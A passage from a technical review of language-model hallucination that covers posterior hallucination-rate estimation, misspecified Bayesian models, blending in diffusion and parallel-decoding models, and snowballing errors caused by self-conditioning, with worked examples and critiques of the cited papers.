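In practice, an estimate uses a finite number of imagined examples, contexts and responses, which adds error. More importantly, the argument assumes that the order of the examples carries no information and that the model's forecasts are close to the true posterior predictive distribution. Falck and colleagues' martingale tests are relevant because of these assumptions.

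### How well the estimates match observed errors

Jesson and colleagues first tested the estimator on curves whose true mechanism they knew. They used 8,000 randomly initialised neural networks to generate curves, with 2,000 noisy points on each, and trained a transformer similar to Llama 2 to predict the points in sequence. They compared the estimated and true rates on 200 new curves, with $\epsilon$ at 0.05. In an illustration with two points in the prompt, both rates were lowest near those points. With 100 points, both were low everywhere.

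On average, however, the estimate was lower than the true rate, especially for long prompts. Jesson and colleagues suggest that the model's forecasts were imperfect, and also that the two rates are different quantities, since one concerns a single mechanism and the other an average over many. The difference in definition can't explain a shortfall in the average over many curves. The new curves came from the same distribution as the training curves, so for an exact Bayesian predictor the two rates would agree on average:

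$$\mathbb{E}\big[h^*_\epsilon(f^*, x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[h^*_\epsilon(f^*, x) \mid D_n\big]\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[h_\epsilon(x)\big]$$

Initial experiments with other values of $M$, $K$ and $N$ showed the same shortfall, so imperfect forecasts seem the more likely cause. In a test on straight lines and cubic curves, Jesson and colleagues computed the posterior exactly and found the estimates close to the exact posterior hallucination rate. They read this as support for the difference between the two quantities. But these prompts had only one, two or eight points, and the shortfall had been worst in long prompts.

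They then tried six language tasks with prompts of 2 to 32 examples. The tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative (SST2), separate opinions from plot summaries (Subjectivity), sort news by topic (AG News), decide whether two medical questions mean the same thing (Medical QP), decide whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), and resolve pronouns (WNLI). For each query, the program generated ten contexts, each with five additional examples.

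The true mechanism was unavailable, so Jesson and colleagues compared the estimates with two substitutes. One of them, the "model hallucination rate", uses real examples in place of the imagined ones and measures how often the model then assigns the original responses a low probability. With $\epsilon$ at 0.05, the estimates for Llama-2-7B followed this rate closely on all six tasks. This is a weak test of accuracy because both numbers come from the same model, so they could match even if the model's predictions for the task are wrong.

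The other substitute was the plain error rate, for which they set $\epsilon$ to 0.75. An example with two labels shows why the value is so high. If a mechanism gives one label with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.2, an $\epsilon$ of 0.05 leaves both in the likely set, so neither can be a hallucination. Any $\epsilon$ above 0.5 leaves only the more probable label, which is closer to what people mean by the correct answer.

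With this setting, the estimates followed Llama's error rate on SST2, Subjectivity and AG News. On SST2, they explained 70% of the variance in the error rate and were off by an average of 4 percentage points. Doubling both the number of contexts and the number of responses raised the explained variance to 76%. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama, with the original settings, it was only 67%. The estimates diverged from the error rate on Medical QP, RTE and WNLI. Llama did little better than random guessing on these tasks, and Jesson and colleagues conclude that its forecasts for them approximated the posterior predictive distribution poorly.

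For Gemma-2-9B, a Google model from 2024, the estimates followed the error rate on every task except WNLI, including Medical QP, where Gemma was also close to guessing. Jesson and colleagues call this result surprising, and it suggests that accuracy on a task does not fully predict whether the estimator works. Both models were small and chose among a few fixed labels, so the results are only weak evidence about today's much larger models or about open-ended questions.

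Later papers have used the sampling step for other purposes. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* compared it with its own method of separating the two kinds of uncertainty, using Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) has a model answer the same question several times in sequence instead of in independent samples. On standard question-answering tests, calibration improved once the model's forecasts had stabilised, and accuracy did not fall. But stable forecasts can still be wrong, and the posterior hallucination rate has the same limitation.

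### When training never included the true source

Jesson and colleagues distinguish errors that more examples could fix from errors that they could not, and the posterior hallucination rate covers only the first kind. Suppose a user wants the integral of $x^2$ from −3 to 3 as a fraction. A model that has learned calculus may reply "18", and a few examples in the right format would lead it to "18/1". A model that never learned calculus may reply "42", and examples may not help it.

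The second can arise when the true source is a latent state that was absent from training, which is different from an unseen statement. The word "Olympics" may appear in training millions of times even if no training document follows the labelling rule behind a particular prompt. The posterior must then divide all its probability among the wrong sources, as in the earlier case of a fair coin and a predictor that considered only biased ones.

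For example, suppose there are two possible labels and the true rule is C, but the model considers only rules A and B. Rule A gives the same label as C on 80% of inputs and rule B on 60%. They both match C on the same 50% of inputs, so A and B disagree on 40%. The model assumes that each label in the prompt is wrong with probability 0.1. An example that matches A but not B therefore multiplies the odds in favour of A by nine.

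The table assumes equal priors and rules that match C at exactly these rates in the prompt. The model answers new queries by sampling a rule from the posterior and applying it without mistakes. Both rates are averages over new queries.

| Examples | Posterior for A | Estimated hallucination rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| 5 | 0.900 | 7.2% | 22.0% |
| 10 | 0.988 | 1.0% | 20.2% |
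| 20 | 0.99985 | 0.01% | 20.0% |

The estimated rate measures only the doubt between A and B, which the examples soon remove. A is wrong on 20% of inputs, so the actual error rate can't fall below that. Imagining more examples wouldn't help, because they would also follow A or B.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) study this situation in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*. They prove that the posterior concentrates near the candidates with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. The theorem assumes that the observations are independent, the smallest divergence is finite, the prior gives enough weight to the neighbourhood of the closest candidate, and the set of candidates is not too complex. It does not require the closest candidate to be a good one. In the case of A and B, the divergence per labelled example is 0.545 nats for A and 0.984 for B. Because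 of this difference of 0.439 nats, each labelled example multiplies the odds in favour of A by about 1.55 on average.

Two candidates can also be equally close. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that the posterior is then confined to a set that may contain several candidates, and need not settle into any fixed distribution over them. If A and B both matched C on 70% of inputs, the examples that separate them would support each equally often. After 40 such examples, the posterior would exceed 0.98 for one rule or the other about 87% of the time, by chance. Biologists have met a similar problem when reconstructing evolutionary trees. *Introduction. Statistical and computational challenges in molecular phylogenetics and evolution* (2008) describes how Bayesian methods can become increasingly certain of an incorrect tree when several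 trees are about equally good and the dataset is large.

A missing source can lead to overconfidence or underconfidence. *Variational bagging* (2025) notes that the ranges from a wrong model's posterior cannot in general be expected to contain the best available parameter value at their stated rate, even with unlimited data. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) notes that these ranges can be too narrow or too wide, depending on the true distribution. The estimated hallucination rate is therefore unreliable when the source is missing, but it is not necessarily too low.

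### Inconsistent answers and repeated errors

Doubt between known sources makes the answers vary when a user repeats a question. With posterior weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and independent sampling, the chance that ten answers all agree is about 3%. With the posterior from the last row of the table, ten answers to a query on which A and B disagree would all agree more than 99% of the time, and they would all be wrong whenever A is wrong. Methods that look for disagreement among sampled answers, such as semantic entropy, can therefore detect errors from doubt between sources much more easily than errors from a missing source.

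This contrast assumes that the model samples from the exact posterior. A program that always outputs the most likely answer will answer consistently in both cases. Trained networks may also stop following the posterior when a prompt is very improbable under their training distribution. Müller and colleagues trained a transformer on step functions and then gave it increasingly improbable data, and it eventually did something close to copying the nearest point. A prompt from a truly unfamiliar source might therefore produce erratic answers instead of a confident error.

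Checking how well the favoured source fits the examples can reveal a missing source. If A were the true rule, 10% of the labels in the prompt should conflict with it, but 20% do. With 20 examples, that means four conflicts, and a true rule A would produce at least that many 13% of the time. With 100 examples, it means 20 conflicts, and the probability of at least that many is about 0.2%. The posterior for A would be nearly 1 in both prompts, because it only compares A with B.

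In *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024) turned this idea into a test for models whose sources are not explicit. The model generates further examples as before, adds them to the context, and generates an artificial dataset from the result. The test compares the model's loss on this dataset with its loss on real examples that were not in the prompt. If the real examples nearly always have the higher loss, the model probably does not suit the task.

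They tried this with Llama-2-7B on two tasks it could do, SST2 and AG News, and two on which it was close to guessing, Medical QP and RTE. With the enlarged context, the test told the two groups apart with better than 50% accuracy at every threshold tried. In another experiment, they trained a model on small images of house numbers and tested it on house numbers, handwritten digits and ordinary photographs. When the model had to fill in the missing half of a photograph, it sometimes used content from the domain it was trained on. The test identified unfamiliar kinds of image with more than 67% accuracy; calling every image unfamiliar would give 67%.

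These thresholds are low, so the reported minimums show only that the test is somewhat informative. The test also needs real examples with known answers, which the posterior hallucination rate does not. A user with a single question and no examples with known answers cannot use either method to establish whether the model's training included the right source.

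## Can the best average answer be one that no hidden source would give?

When a model samples from the wrong source, as with "Olympics" in the labelling example, its answer is still one that some source would give. In *Are Hallucinations Bad Estimations?*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025; not the Liu and colleagues who proposed the unified definition of hallucination) describe an error in which the output falls between the answers of several sources and is improbable under all of them. They argue that even a perfect estimator with unlimited capacity makes this error, because training rewards the best average answer. This applies to a language model only if the model outputs an average.

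### Improbable under every source

Write $f_i(a)$ for the probability that source $i$ gives to an output $a$, or the probability density if outputs are continuous. For a tolerance $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the output δ-hallucinates if

$$f_i(a) \le \delta \quad \text{for every source } i$$

Suppose a prompt asks for a picture of an animal, and one hidden source produces pictures of cats while the other produces pictures of dogs. A clear picture of a cat passes because it is probable under one source, but a picture of a creature halfway between a cat and a dog fails because it is improbable under both.

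An answer is not a δ-hallucination if at least one source would give it, even if that source is the wrong one. In the labelling example, neither "Sports" nor "Olympics" counts as a δ-hallucination, because each is certain under one of the two rules. The definition therefore excludes errors that come from uncertainty about which known source applies.

A fixed $\delta$ is also hard to interpret, because a threshold makes sense only relative to how probable ordinary outputs are. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of one metre has a peak density of 0.40 per metre, or 0.004 per centimetre. With $\delta = 0.01$, changing the unit to centimetres would make every output a hallucination. Similarly, a long text can fall below $\delta$ even when each token is likely. If a source gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a probability of only 0.00003.

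### Why squared error favours the mean

The main results of Liu and colleagues concern a model that must output a single point $a$ and pays the squared distance to the actual outcome $A$. Let $m$ be the mean of $A$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\|a - A\|^2 = \|a - m\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|A - m\|^2$$

The cross term, $2(a-m)\cdot\mathbb{E}[m-A]$, is zero because $m$ is the mean of $A$. Only $\|a-m\|^2$ depends on the model's output $a$, so the best output is $m$. If source $i$ has probability $p_i$ and mean $\mu_i$, then $m = \sum_i p_i \mu_i$, a weighted average of the sources' means.

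For example, take two equally likely normal distributions with variance 1, centred at −5 and 5.

| Output | Expected squared error | Higher of the two densities |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 (the mean) | 26 | 0.0000015 |
| Always 5 | 51 | 0.40 |
| A random draw from the mixture | 52 | Below 0.01 in about 0.7% of draws |

Answering 0 roughly halves the expected error, although both sources are very unlikely to produce a value near 0. Sampling has the largest error but almost always gives a value that one of the sources could plausibly produce.

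Liu and colleagues prove that the optimum δ-hallucinates for infinitely many distributions, by placing normal distributions far apart and balancing their means at zero. The proof shows that such distributions exist, but does not establish how common they are. If the two centres were only at −1 and 1, the density at 0 would be 0.24 under each, and the mean would be an ordinary output. A second theorem extends the result to estimators within a distance $\epsilon$ of the optimum, by moving the centres further out.

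They also consider inputs that contain a hint about the source. Their theorem assumes that the estimator is Lipschitz, meaning that a change in the input changes the output by at most $L$ times as much. With $L = 10$, a hint of size 0.1 can move the output from 0 to at most 1, where the higher of the two densities is still only 0.00013. But by their definition the hint identifies the source, so the optimal answer would be 5, and the theorem describes an estimator too smooth to use the hint to get there.

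### Does the result carry over to log loss?

Language models train on log loss, and Liu and colleagues claim that all their results remain valid for it. However, the ideal minimiser of log loss is the true distribution, not its mean. Let $H$ be the set of outputs that δ-hallucinate. A model $q$ that samples from the true distribution produces them with probability

$$q(H) = \sum_i p_i \, P(A \in H \mid \text{source } i)$$

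The right side is how often the real sources produce such outputs, so the ideal model δ-hallucinates exactly as often as real text does. In the example, that rate is 0.7%, the share of draws that fall more than 2.7 units from the centre of the source that produced them.

In Appendix C of the paper, Liu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion by treating the whole forecast as the output. They show, correctly, that the forecast with the lowest log loss is the average of the sources' probability vectors. They then suppose that there are $N$ sources, each with probability vectors normally distributed around a vector that gives probability 1 to a single class, and that this class is different for each source. The average forecast gives each class probability $1/N$. This forecast is far from the center of every source's distribution, so it has a low density under all of them.

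The same argument would make every forecast for a fair coin a hallucination, because the forecast (0.5, 0.5) resembles neither possible toss, (1, 0) or (0, 1). But sampling from that forecast gives heads or tails. In the construction of Appendix C, a sampled class has an average probability of 1 under one of the sources, so it isn't a δ-hallucination.

The proof also contains an arithmetic error. At the largest variance it allows, the exponential factor equals $\delta$, not $\delta^2/2$. With two sources and $\delta = 0.01$, the paper's density formula gives 0.017, which is above the threshold. Halving the variance lowers the density to 0.0002, so this error is easy to fix. The confusion between a forecast and an output is more serious, because the claim about language models depends on it.

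### The lower bound

Liu and colleagues also give a lower bound on the probability that the squared-error optimum δ-hallucinates. They treat each source's mean $\mu_i$ as random, as if every new problem came with newly drawn sources. The probability is therefore over problems, not over repeated answers to one prompt. They assume that all the means have the same expected value $\mu_0$ and are independent of one another. The bound is

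$$P_H > \prod_{i=1}^{N} P_i K_i, \qquad K_i = \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}[(\mu_i-\mu_0)^2]\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}[(\mu_i-\mu_0)^4]}$$

The theorem doesn't define $P_i$, which is not the source's probability $p_i$. The proof in Appendix B.5 shows that it stands for

$$P_i = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha_i^2}\right)(1-\theta_i)^2, \qquad \theta_i = \frac{(\alpha_i d + r)^2}{\sigma_i}$$

at the value of $\alpha_i$ that makes it largest. Here $d$ is the standard deviation of the optimum, $\sigma_i$ is the variance of $\mu_i$, and $r$ is the greatest distance from a source's mean at which its density can exceed $\delta$. The theorem applies only if some $\alpha_i$ above 1 keeps $\theta_i$ at or below 1 for every source.

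Each factor combines two standard inequalities. Chebyshev's inequality gives a probability of at least $1 - 1/\alpha_i^2$ that the optimum is within $\alpha_i d$ of $\mu_0$. The Paley–Zygmund inequality gives a probability of at least $(1-\theta_i)^2 K_i$ that $\mu_i$ is more than $\alpha_i d + r$ from $\mu_0$. If both conditions hold, the optimum is outside the region where source $i$ has a density above $\delta$. $K_i$ is the inverse of the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, and equals 1/3 for normally distributed means.

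Since every factor is below 1, the product tends to shrink as sources are added. The table's values are for equally likely sources whose means are normally distributed with equal variance, and for $r = 0$, which makes the bound as large as possible.

| Sources | $P_i$ | $P_i K_i$ | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.028 | 0.0094 | 0.00009 |
| 5 | 0.182 | 0.061 | 0.0000008 |
| 10 | 0.338 | 0.113 | 0.0000000003 |

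When $r$ is this small, the true probability is close to 1, because the average of several scattered means almost never matches any of them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is relatively loose, and here it is so loose that it gives essentially no information about frequency.

The proof also has a gap, because it multiplies the probabilities for the different sources as though the events were independent. The means are assumed to be independent, but every event also involves the same optimum, which is an average of all the means. The inequality may still be true, given how small the product is, but proving it needs a different argument.

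### Coins, chatbots and cats

In one of three experiments, Liu and colleagues used 4, 6 or 10 coins with different chances of heads, tossed a selection, and trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the total number of heads from the coins' labels. The datasets came from 20,000 to 40,000 flips. Over five runs for each setting, the conditional probability of the predicted totals did not rise as training loss fell. The paper shows this only in graphs.

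This task doesn't really test the theory, because there is no gap between modes for the average to fall into. The distribution of the total number of heads from a known set of coins has a single peak, and the mean is always within one head of it. For example, with two coins whose chances of heads are 0.9 and 0.2, the mean is 1.1 and the most likely total is 1, with a probability of 0.74.

The language experiment used two Qwen models, fine-tuned on 300 open-ended questions with two answers each, which other chatbots had written. The models' outputs were then compared with the common wrong answers in TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how much of the two strings matches. Each pair in the table gives the results for two random seeds.

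| Passes through the data | Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.198 | 0.187 |
| 2 | 0.234, 0.243 | 0.204, 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.234, 0.249 | 0.212, 0.203 |
| 4 | 0.245, 0.254 | 0.217, 0.210 |

The rise is consistent, but string matching does not measure whether an answer is true. If the listed wrong answer is "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the same matching method gives the correct "The capital of Australia is Canberra" a score of 0.86 and the false "It is Sydney" a score of 0.48. The rising scores show that the outputs shared more characters with the wrong answers, which could come from a change in length or phrasing. Resemblance to the correct answers may have risen just as much.

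A model that repeats a popular misconception makes an error, but probably not a δ-hallucination under this definition, because one kind of source, a writer who believes the misconception, would give the same answer.

In the image experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on 5,558 pictures of cats and 5,139 of dogs. They summarized each picture numerically, fitted a density to each class, and drew a boundary for each class that contained 90% of held-out real pictures. A generated picture counted as a hallucination if it fell outside both boundaries. Training loss fell, but the hallucination rate fluctuated and did not approach zero. The paper again reports these results only in graphs.

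But even a perfect generator would have had a hallucination rate above zero. By construction, 10% of the held-out cats fall outside the cat boundary, and they count as hallucinations unless they fall inside the dog boundary. One of the prompts also asked for a cat on a sofa, but the dataset consists of animal faces, so a faithful picture could easily fall outside the cat boundary.

### When a model does blend its sources

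Suppose half of all texts continue a prompt with "Paris, France" and half with "Rome, Italy". A model that samples one token at a time picks "Paris" or "Rome" with equal probability. If it picks "Paris", all the posterior probability moves to the source that continues with "France", so the two answers never mix. A model that draws the city and the country independently gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25. Half its answers are then "Paris, Italy" or "Rome, France", even though its probabilities for each position are correct.

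So blending requires a step that discards the connection between parts of an answer, or one that outputs an average. Some experimental language models predict an average. Meta's Large Concept Model predicts the next sentence as a vector, a point in a space of meanings, and its simplest version minimises squared error. *Distillation of Meta's Large Concept Models Paper*, a forum summary, reports that this version does not work well. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a related problem in predicting vectors for groups of tokens, which is that squared error measures the distance to a target but does not define which vectors are valid. Its model instead predicts probabilities over a fixed set of entries and uses them to combine the entries. This restricts the averaging but does not remove it, because an even split between two entries would still produce a point between them.

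### Mode interpolation in image models

The clearest evidence of blending comes from diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) define a hallucination as an output with zero or negligible probability under the real data. They call it mode interpolation when such an output lies between two real possibilities.

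They trained a model on 50,000 numbers from three narrow normal distributions centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Some of the 100 million numbers it generated fell in the gaps between the distributions, where there was no training data. Such numbers became rarer with more training data and more denoising steps. When they moved the third centre from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell between it and the centre at 2. On a two-dimensional grid of 25 distributions, the model interpolated only between nearest neighbours.

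Aithal and colleagues trace this to the score, the gradient of the log density, which directs each denoising step. The true score changes abruptly between modes, but the network learns a smoothed version. When they generated samples with the true score, interpolation disappeared.

Liu and colleagues cite this work in support of their theory, but it seems to count against the claim that optimal models must blend. Diffusion models are trained with squared error, so the ideal estimate of the finished image at each step is an average. Early estimates can lie between modes, but they settle on one as the noise is removed. The final output is a sample, and blends appear only because the network's approximation is imperfect.

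More complicated images show similar errors. In one dataset, each picture could contain a triangle, a square and a pentagon, but never two of the same shape, yet about 5% of generated pictures repeated a shape. Here the interpolation took place in the network's internal representation, not between pixels. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands produced hands with extra or missing fingers. Aithal and colleagues offer mode interpolation as an explanation for these errors too, although they could compare the learned score with the true one only for the artificial distributions.

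### Language models that write several tokens at once

Diffusion language models start with a sequence of blanks and fill in several at each step, which makes them faster. They draw the new tokens independently of one another, given the tokens already in place, as in the example of the two cities. *ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim et al., 2025) illustrates the risk with "New City", which combines parts of "New York" and "Mexico City".

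They show that training cannot remove this error. If a model draws several tokens at once, independently of each other, its KL divergence from real text is at least the total correlation, which is the sum of the tokens' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. In the two-city example, each position has 1 bit of entropy and the pair also has 1 bit, so the minimum is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ bit. If the model draws tokens one at a time, the minimum is zero.

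Shuffling a list of $n$ names shows how quickly the problem can grow. Each name can go in any position but must appear exactly once. An ideal model that fills all $n$ positions in parallel, drawing each name independently, produces a valid order with probability $n!/n^n$.

| Names | One at a time | Two at a time | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 100% | 37.5% | 9.4% |
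| 10 | 100% | 24.6% | 0.04% |

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA 1.5, an open diffusion language model, on such lists, and its accuracy fell towards zero as the formula predicts. In a more realistic version with queues of three to six customers, the original model copied a queue almost perfectly however many tokens it drew at once, but its accuracy at shuffling fell from near-perfect to zero as it drew more tokens together. Mercury, a commercial diffusion model, reversed queues almost perfectly but failed to shuffle them more often as they got longer. Ordinary models scored higher on shuffling than on reversing. The difference fits the theory, since a queue can be reversed in only one way but shuffled in many.

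Choosing the most likely token at each position can still produce an answer that no source would give. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which "Harry Potter" and "Star Wars" combine so that "Harry Wars" is the most likely output. With exact forecasts, this can't happen if those are the only two titles, because "Harry" and "Potter" would be equally probable. It can happen with three titles, for example if "Harry Potter" has a probability of 0.4, "Star Wars" 0.35 and "Clone Wars" 0.25. The most likely first word is then "Harry", at 0.4, and the most likely second word is "Wars", at 0.6.

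*Stability-Weighted Decoding for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites a result that drawing several tokens at once is safe when the model's confidence in each is close to 1. How close it must be depends on the number of tokens. In one task that Kang and colleagues analyse, the model must replace one random item in a list. With 100 items, each has a 99% chance of staying the same, but choosing the most likely item at all 100 positions leaves the list unchanged, which is always wrong. Newer methods therefore consider how tokens depend on each other. *Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measures how much revealing one token would change the prediction for another, and *DAPD* (2026) uses the network's attention to pick tokens that are roughly independent.

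There is less evidence on whether parallel drawing causes false claims about the world. *Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) compared Dream-7B, a diffusion model, with Qwen2.5-7B, the ordinary model whose weights it started from. On questions about precise facts from Wikipedia, Dream's hallucination rate was 92.5%, against 89.1% for Qwen. LLaDA-8B also did worse than a similar ordinary model, Llama-3-8B, at 95.1% against 85.9%. But these tests used as many steps as tokens, so drawing many tokens at once can't explain the difference. When Guo and Tan increased the number of steps from 128 to 1,024 on long answers, Dream's factual score rose steadily, while LLaDA's stayed near 0.27. For an answer of fixed length, more steps mean fewer tokens drawn together, so Dream's improvement is consistent with less blending. But the extra steps also gave it more chances to use what it had already written,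 and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

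## Why does a model elaborate a false answer once it has begun one?

A model that writes one token at a time will follow "Paris" with "France", which keeps the answer consistent. But if the model had no strong prediction for the city and sampled "Paris" by chance, it still uses that guess as information when generating the rest of the answer.

The people who wrote the training text usually knew the facts they were reporting, so their words were evidence about those facts. A model's own guess provides no such evidence, but the model conditions on it as if a knowledgeable author had written it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this a self-delusion.

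### Observing a word and choosing one

Suppose that a prompt asks who designed a certain bridge, and two latent states fit it. Writers in state A rely on facts that say the designer was Hill, from Leeds, while writers in state B say it was Costa, from Porto. The posterior is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The model samples "Costa", a name that only B would produce, so Bayes' rule gives

$$P(B \mid \text{Costa}) = \frac{0.4 \times 1}{0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 1} = 1$$

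The model now adds "from Porto" with probability 1, and B's other details follow just as fluently.

This is correct as a prediction of text, because every document that names Costa comes from B. But the name is poor evidence about who designed the bridge, because the model picked it with a random draw that didn't depend on the real designer. If the chance that Costa designed the bridge was 40% before the draw, it is still 40% after.

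Ortega and colleagues express the difference with two formulas. Let $\theta$ be the latent state, $a$ the word, and $o$ something that the model observes afterwards, such as the user's reply. If someone else wrote $a$, the posterior is

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(a \mid \theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

If the model chose $a$ itself, the posterior should be

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

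The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$, from the study of causation, marks $a$ as an intervention. The second formula leaves out $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability that an informed author would have chosen the word. In the example, this factor is 0 for A and 1 for B, and without it the posterior stays at 0.6 and 0.4. The model can still learn from the user's reply, but not from its own words.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a similar case, in which a model uncertain about who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell" and then continues from a text that names Maxwell as the author. Ortega and colleagues point out that this problem remains however capable the model is and however much data it has. It therefore differs from exposure bias, the difficulty a model has with its own mistakes because it trained only on human text.

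However, self-conditioning does not necessarily increase the average number of false statements. Suppose an answer has three details, and A's facts are the true ones in 60% of such cases. The table compares a model that conditions on its own words with one that ignores them and draws each detail independently with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4.

| | Conditions on its own words | Draws each detail afresh |
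|---|---|---|
| Average number of false details | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| All three true | 52% | 15.5% |
| All three false | 48% | 12.5% |

A model that draws each detail afresh, without conditioning on what it has already written, often mixes details from different answers, as in "Hill, from Porto". When the model conditions on its own earlier words, its errors are concentrated in answers that are false throughout, which contain no contradiction that might warn a reader.

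Treating its own choices as evidence does more harm when a model has to learn from results. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model imitates an expert who picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%, but it doesn't know which machine is best. If it picks machine 3 and treats this as the expert's choice, the odds that machine 3 rather than any given rival is the best rise sixfold. A loss then divides those odds by three, which leaves them twice as high as before the bet. In one run the model chose machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times, although machine 1 was the best. When the researchers treated the model's choices as interventions rather than as the expert's, it was mostly choosing machine 1 by the end of all three runs.

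The two formulas give similar results if the prompt leaves little doubt about the latent state. Where doubt remains, Ortega and colleagues propose "counterfactual teaching", in which the model continues from its own words and someone who knows the facts supplies the word that the expert would have written next. Recorded text can't replace the expert, because an author who knew about Hill would rarely write the mistaken name "Costa", so their documents would rarely show how to correct it.

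*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) makes the related point that a word in human text has to fit what the person wrote next, whereas a generated continuation adapts to whatever word came before. The researchers put generated or random tokens inside human text and measured the log loss on the first human token afterwards. Random tokens raised the loss by 6.4, and fluent generated text raised it by more. We would expect this if fluent text gives the model misleading evidence about the source and random text gives it hardly any, although awkward mid-sentence joins may also have contributed.

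### Snowballing errors

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested whether models defend wrong answers with claims they can recognise as false. They gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The first set asked whether a number was prime, the second whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the third whether a list of 12 flights connected two cities. The correct answer was always yes in the first set and always no in the other two.

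Both models began their answers with "yes" or "no" at least 95% of the time and then gave a justification. GPT-4, for example, answered that 9677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but in a separate session it answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. The researchers used separate sessions to check the claims behind every wrong answer.

| Task | ChatGPT: wrong answers | False claim recognised | GPT-4: wrong answers | False claim recognised |
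|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 82.0% | 96.6% | 88.4% | 94.3% |
| Primes | 67.8% | 36.9% | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 64.1% | 87.0% | 74.3% |

Zhang and colleagues report average recognition rates of 67% for ChatGPT and 87% for GPT-4. (They report 68.6% for ChatGPT on senators, but their counts, 98 of 153, give 64.1%.) The error rates are weak evidence of general ability, because every question in a set had the same answer, and a model that tended to give the other answer would fail nearly all of them. A tendency to answer "no" would also have raised the recognition rates, since the claims being checked were false.

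The pattern fits the theory of Ortega and colleagues. A person who writes "No, it is not prime" has usually found a factor already, but the model has to choose "No" before doing any calculation. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, the error rate fell from 60% to 9% for ChatGPT and from 83% to 4% for GPT-4. Even so, 55 of GPT-4's 58 remaining wrong answers included a claim that it could recognise as false. The model would probably not have made these errors without the earlier mistake. In the bridge example, by contrast, it had no way of knowing who the designer was.

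### Do newer models correct themselves?

Models sometimes contradict their own mistakes. *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI* (2026) quotes a model that named the Oder as the river through Braunschweig and then added that it does not flow through the city.

Errors still tend to follow errors. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examined long answers from Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched off. A claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one in the smallest model, and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter model. But the chance of a false claim after a true one was 0.74 in the smallest model and only 0.29 in the larger one. This implies that the chance after a false claim also fell, from about 0.80 to 0.50, so the larger model was more accurate after both true and false claims. Neighbouring claims may also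 be false because both concern an obscure subject. Chakrabarti tried to control for this by including only answers that contained both true and false claims, which probably removes part of the effect of obscurity.

Results for models that reason at length before answering are mixed. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested tasks with many turns and found that models made more mistakes when the conversation already contained their own mistakes. Larger models were no less prone to this. With reasoning on, however, the accuracy of Qwen3 models at turn 100 stayed stable even when all their earlier answers had been wrong. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on some tests, but less often on LogiQA2, a logic test.

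Models seem to recover less easily from flawed reasoning than from a wrong final answer. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), reasoning models did worse when the prompt contained a failed attempt, though the most advanced ones were less affected. On a number puzzle, their new solutions resembled the failed one, and labelling the attempt incorrect did not fix this. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), large models identified irrelevant thoughts almost perfectly, but often failed to recover when researchers inserted the same thoughts into their reasoning. Perhaps a model can replace a wrong answer by solving the problem again, whereas flawed reasoning influences the new attempt.

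*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how often models corrected an error in their own output with how often they corrected the same error in a user's message. The average "blind spot" for their own errors was 64.5%. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports that this average covers 14 open models without reasoning training. Adding a word that signals a correction reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. This makes sense if the model is inferring the source of the text, because such a word is evidence that the writer has just noticed a mistake.

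Some models can also partly distinguish their own words from other people's. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude models typically disown a reply that researchers wrote for them. If they do this by checking how likely they were to write the reply, the check won't catch a guess like "Costa", which had a probability of 0.4.

### Does the model have the right answer when it starts a wrong one?

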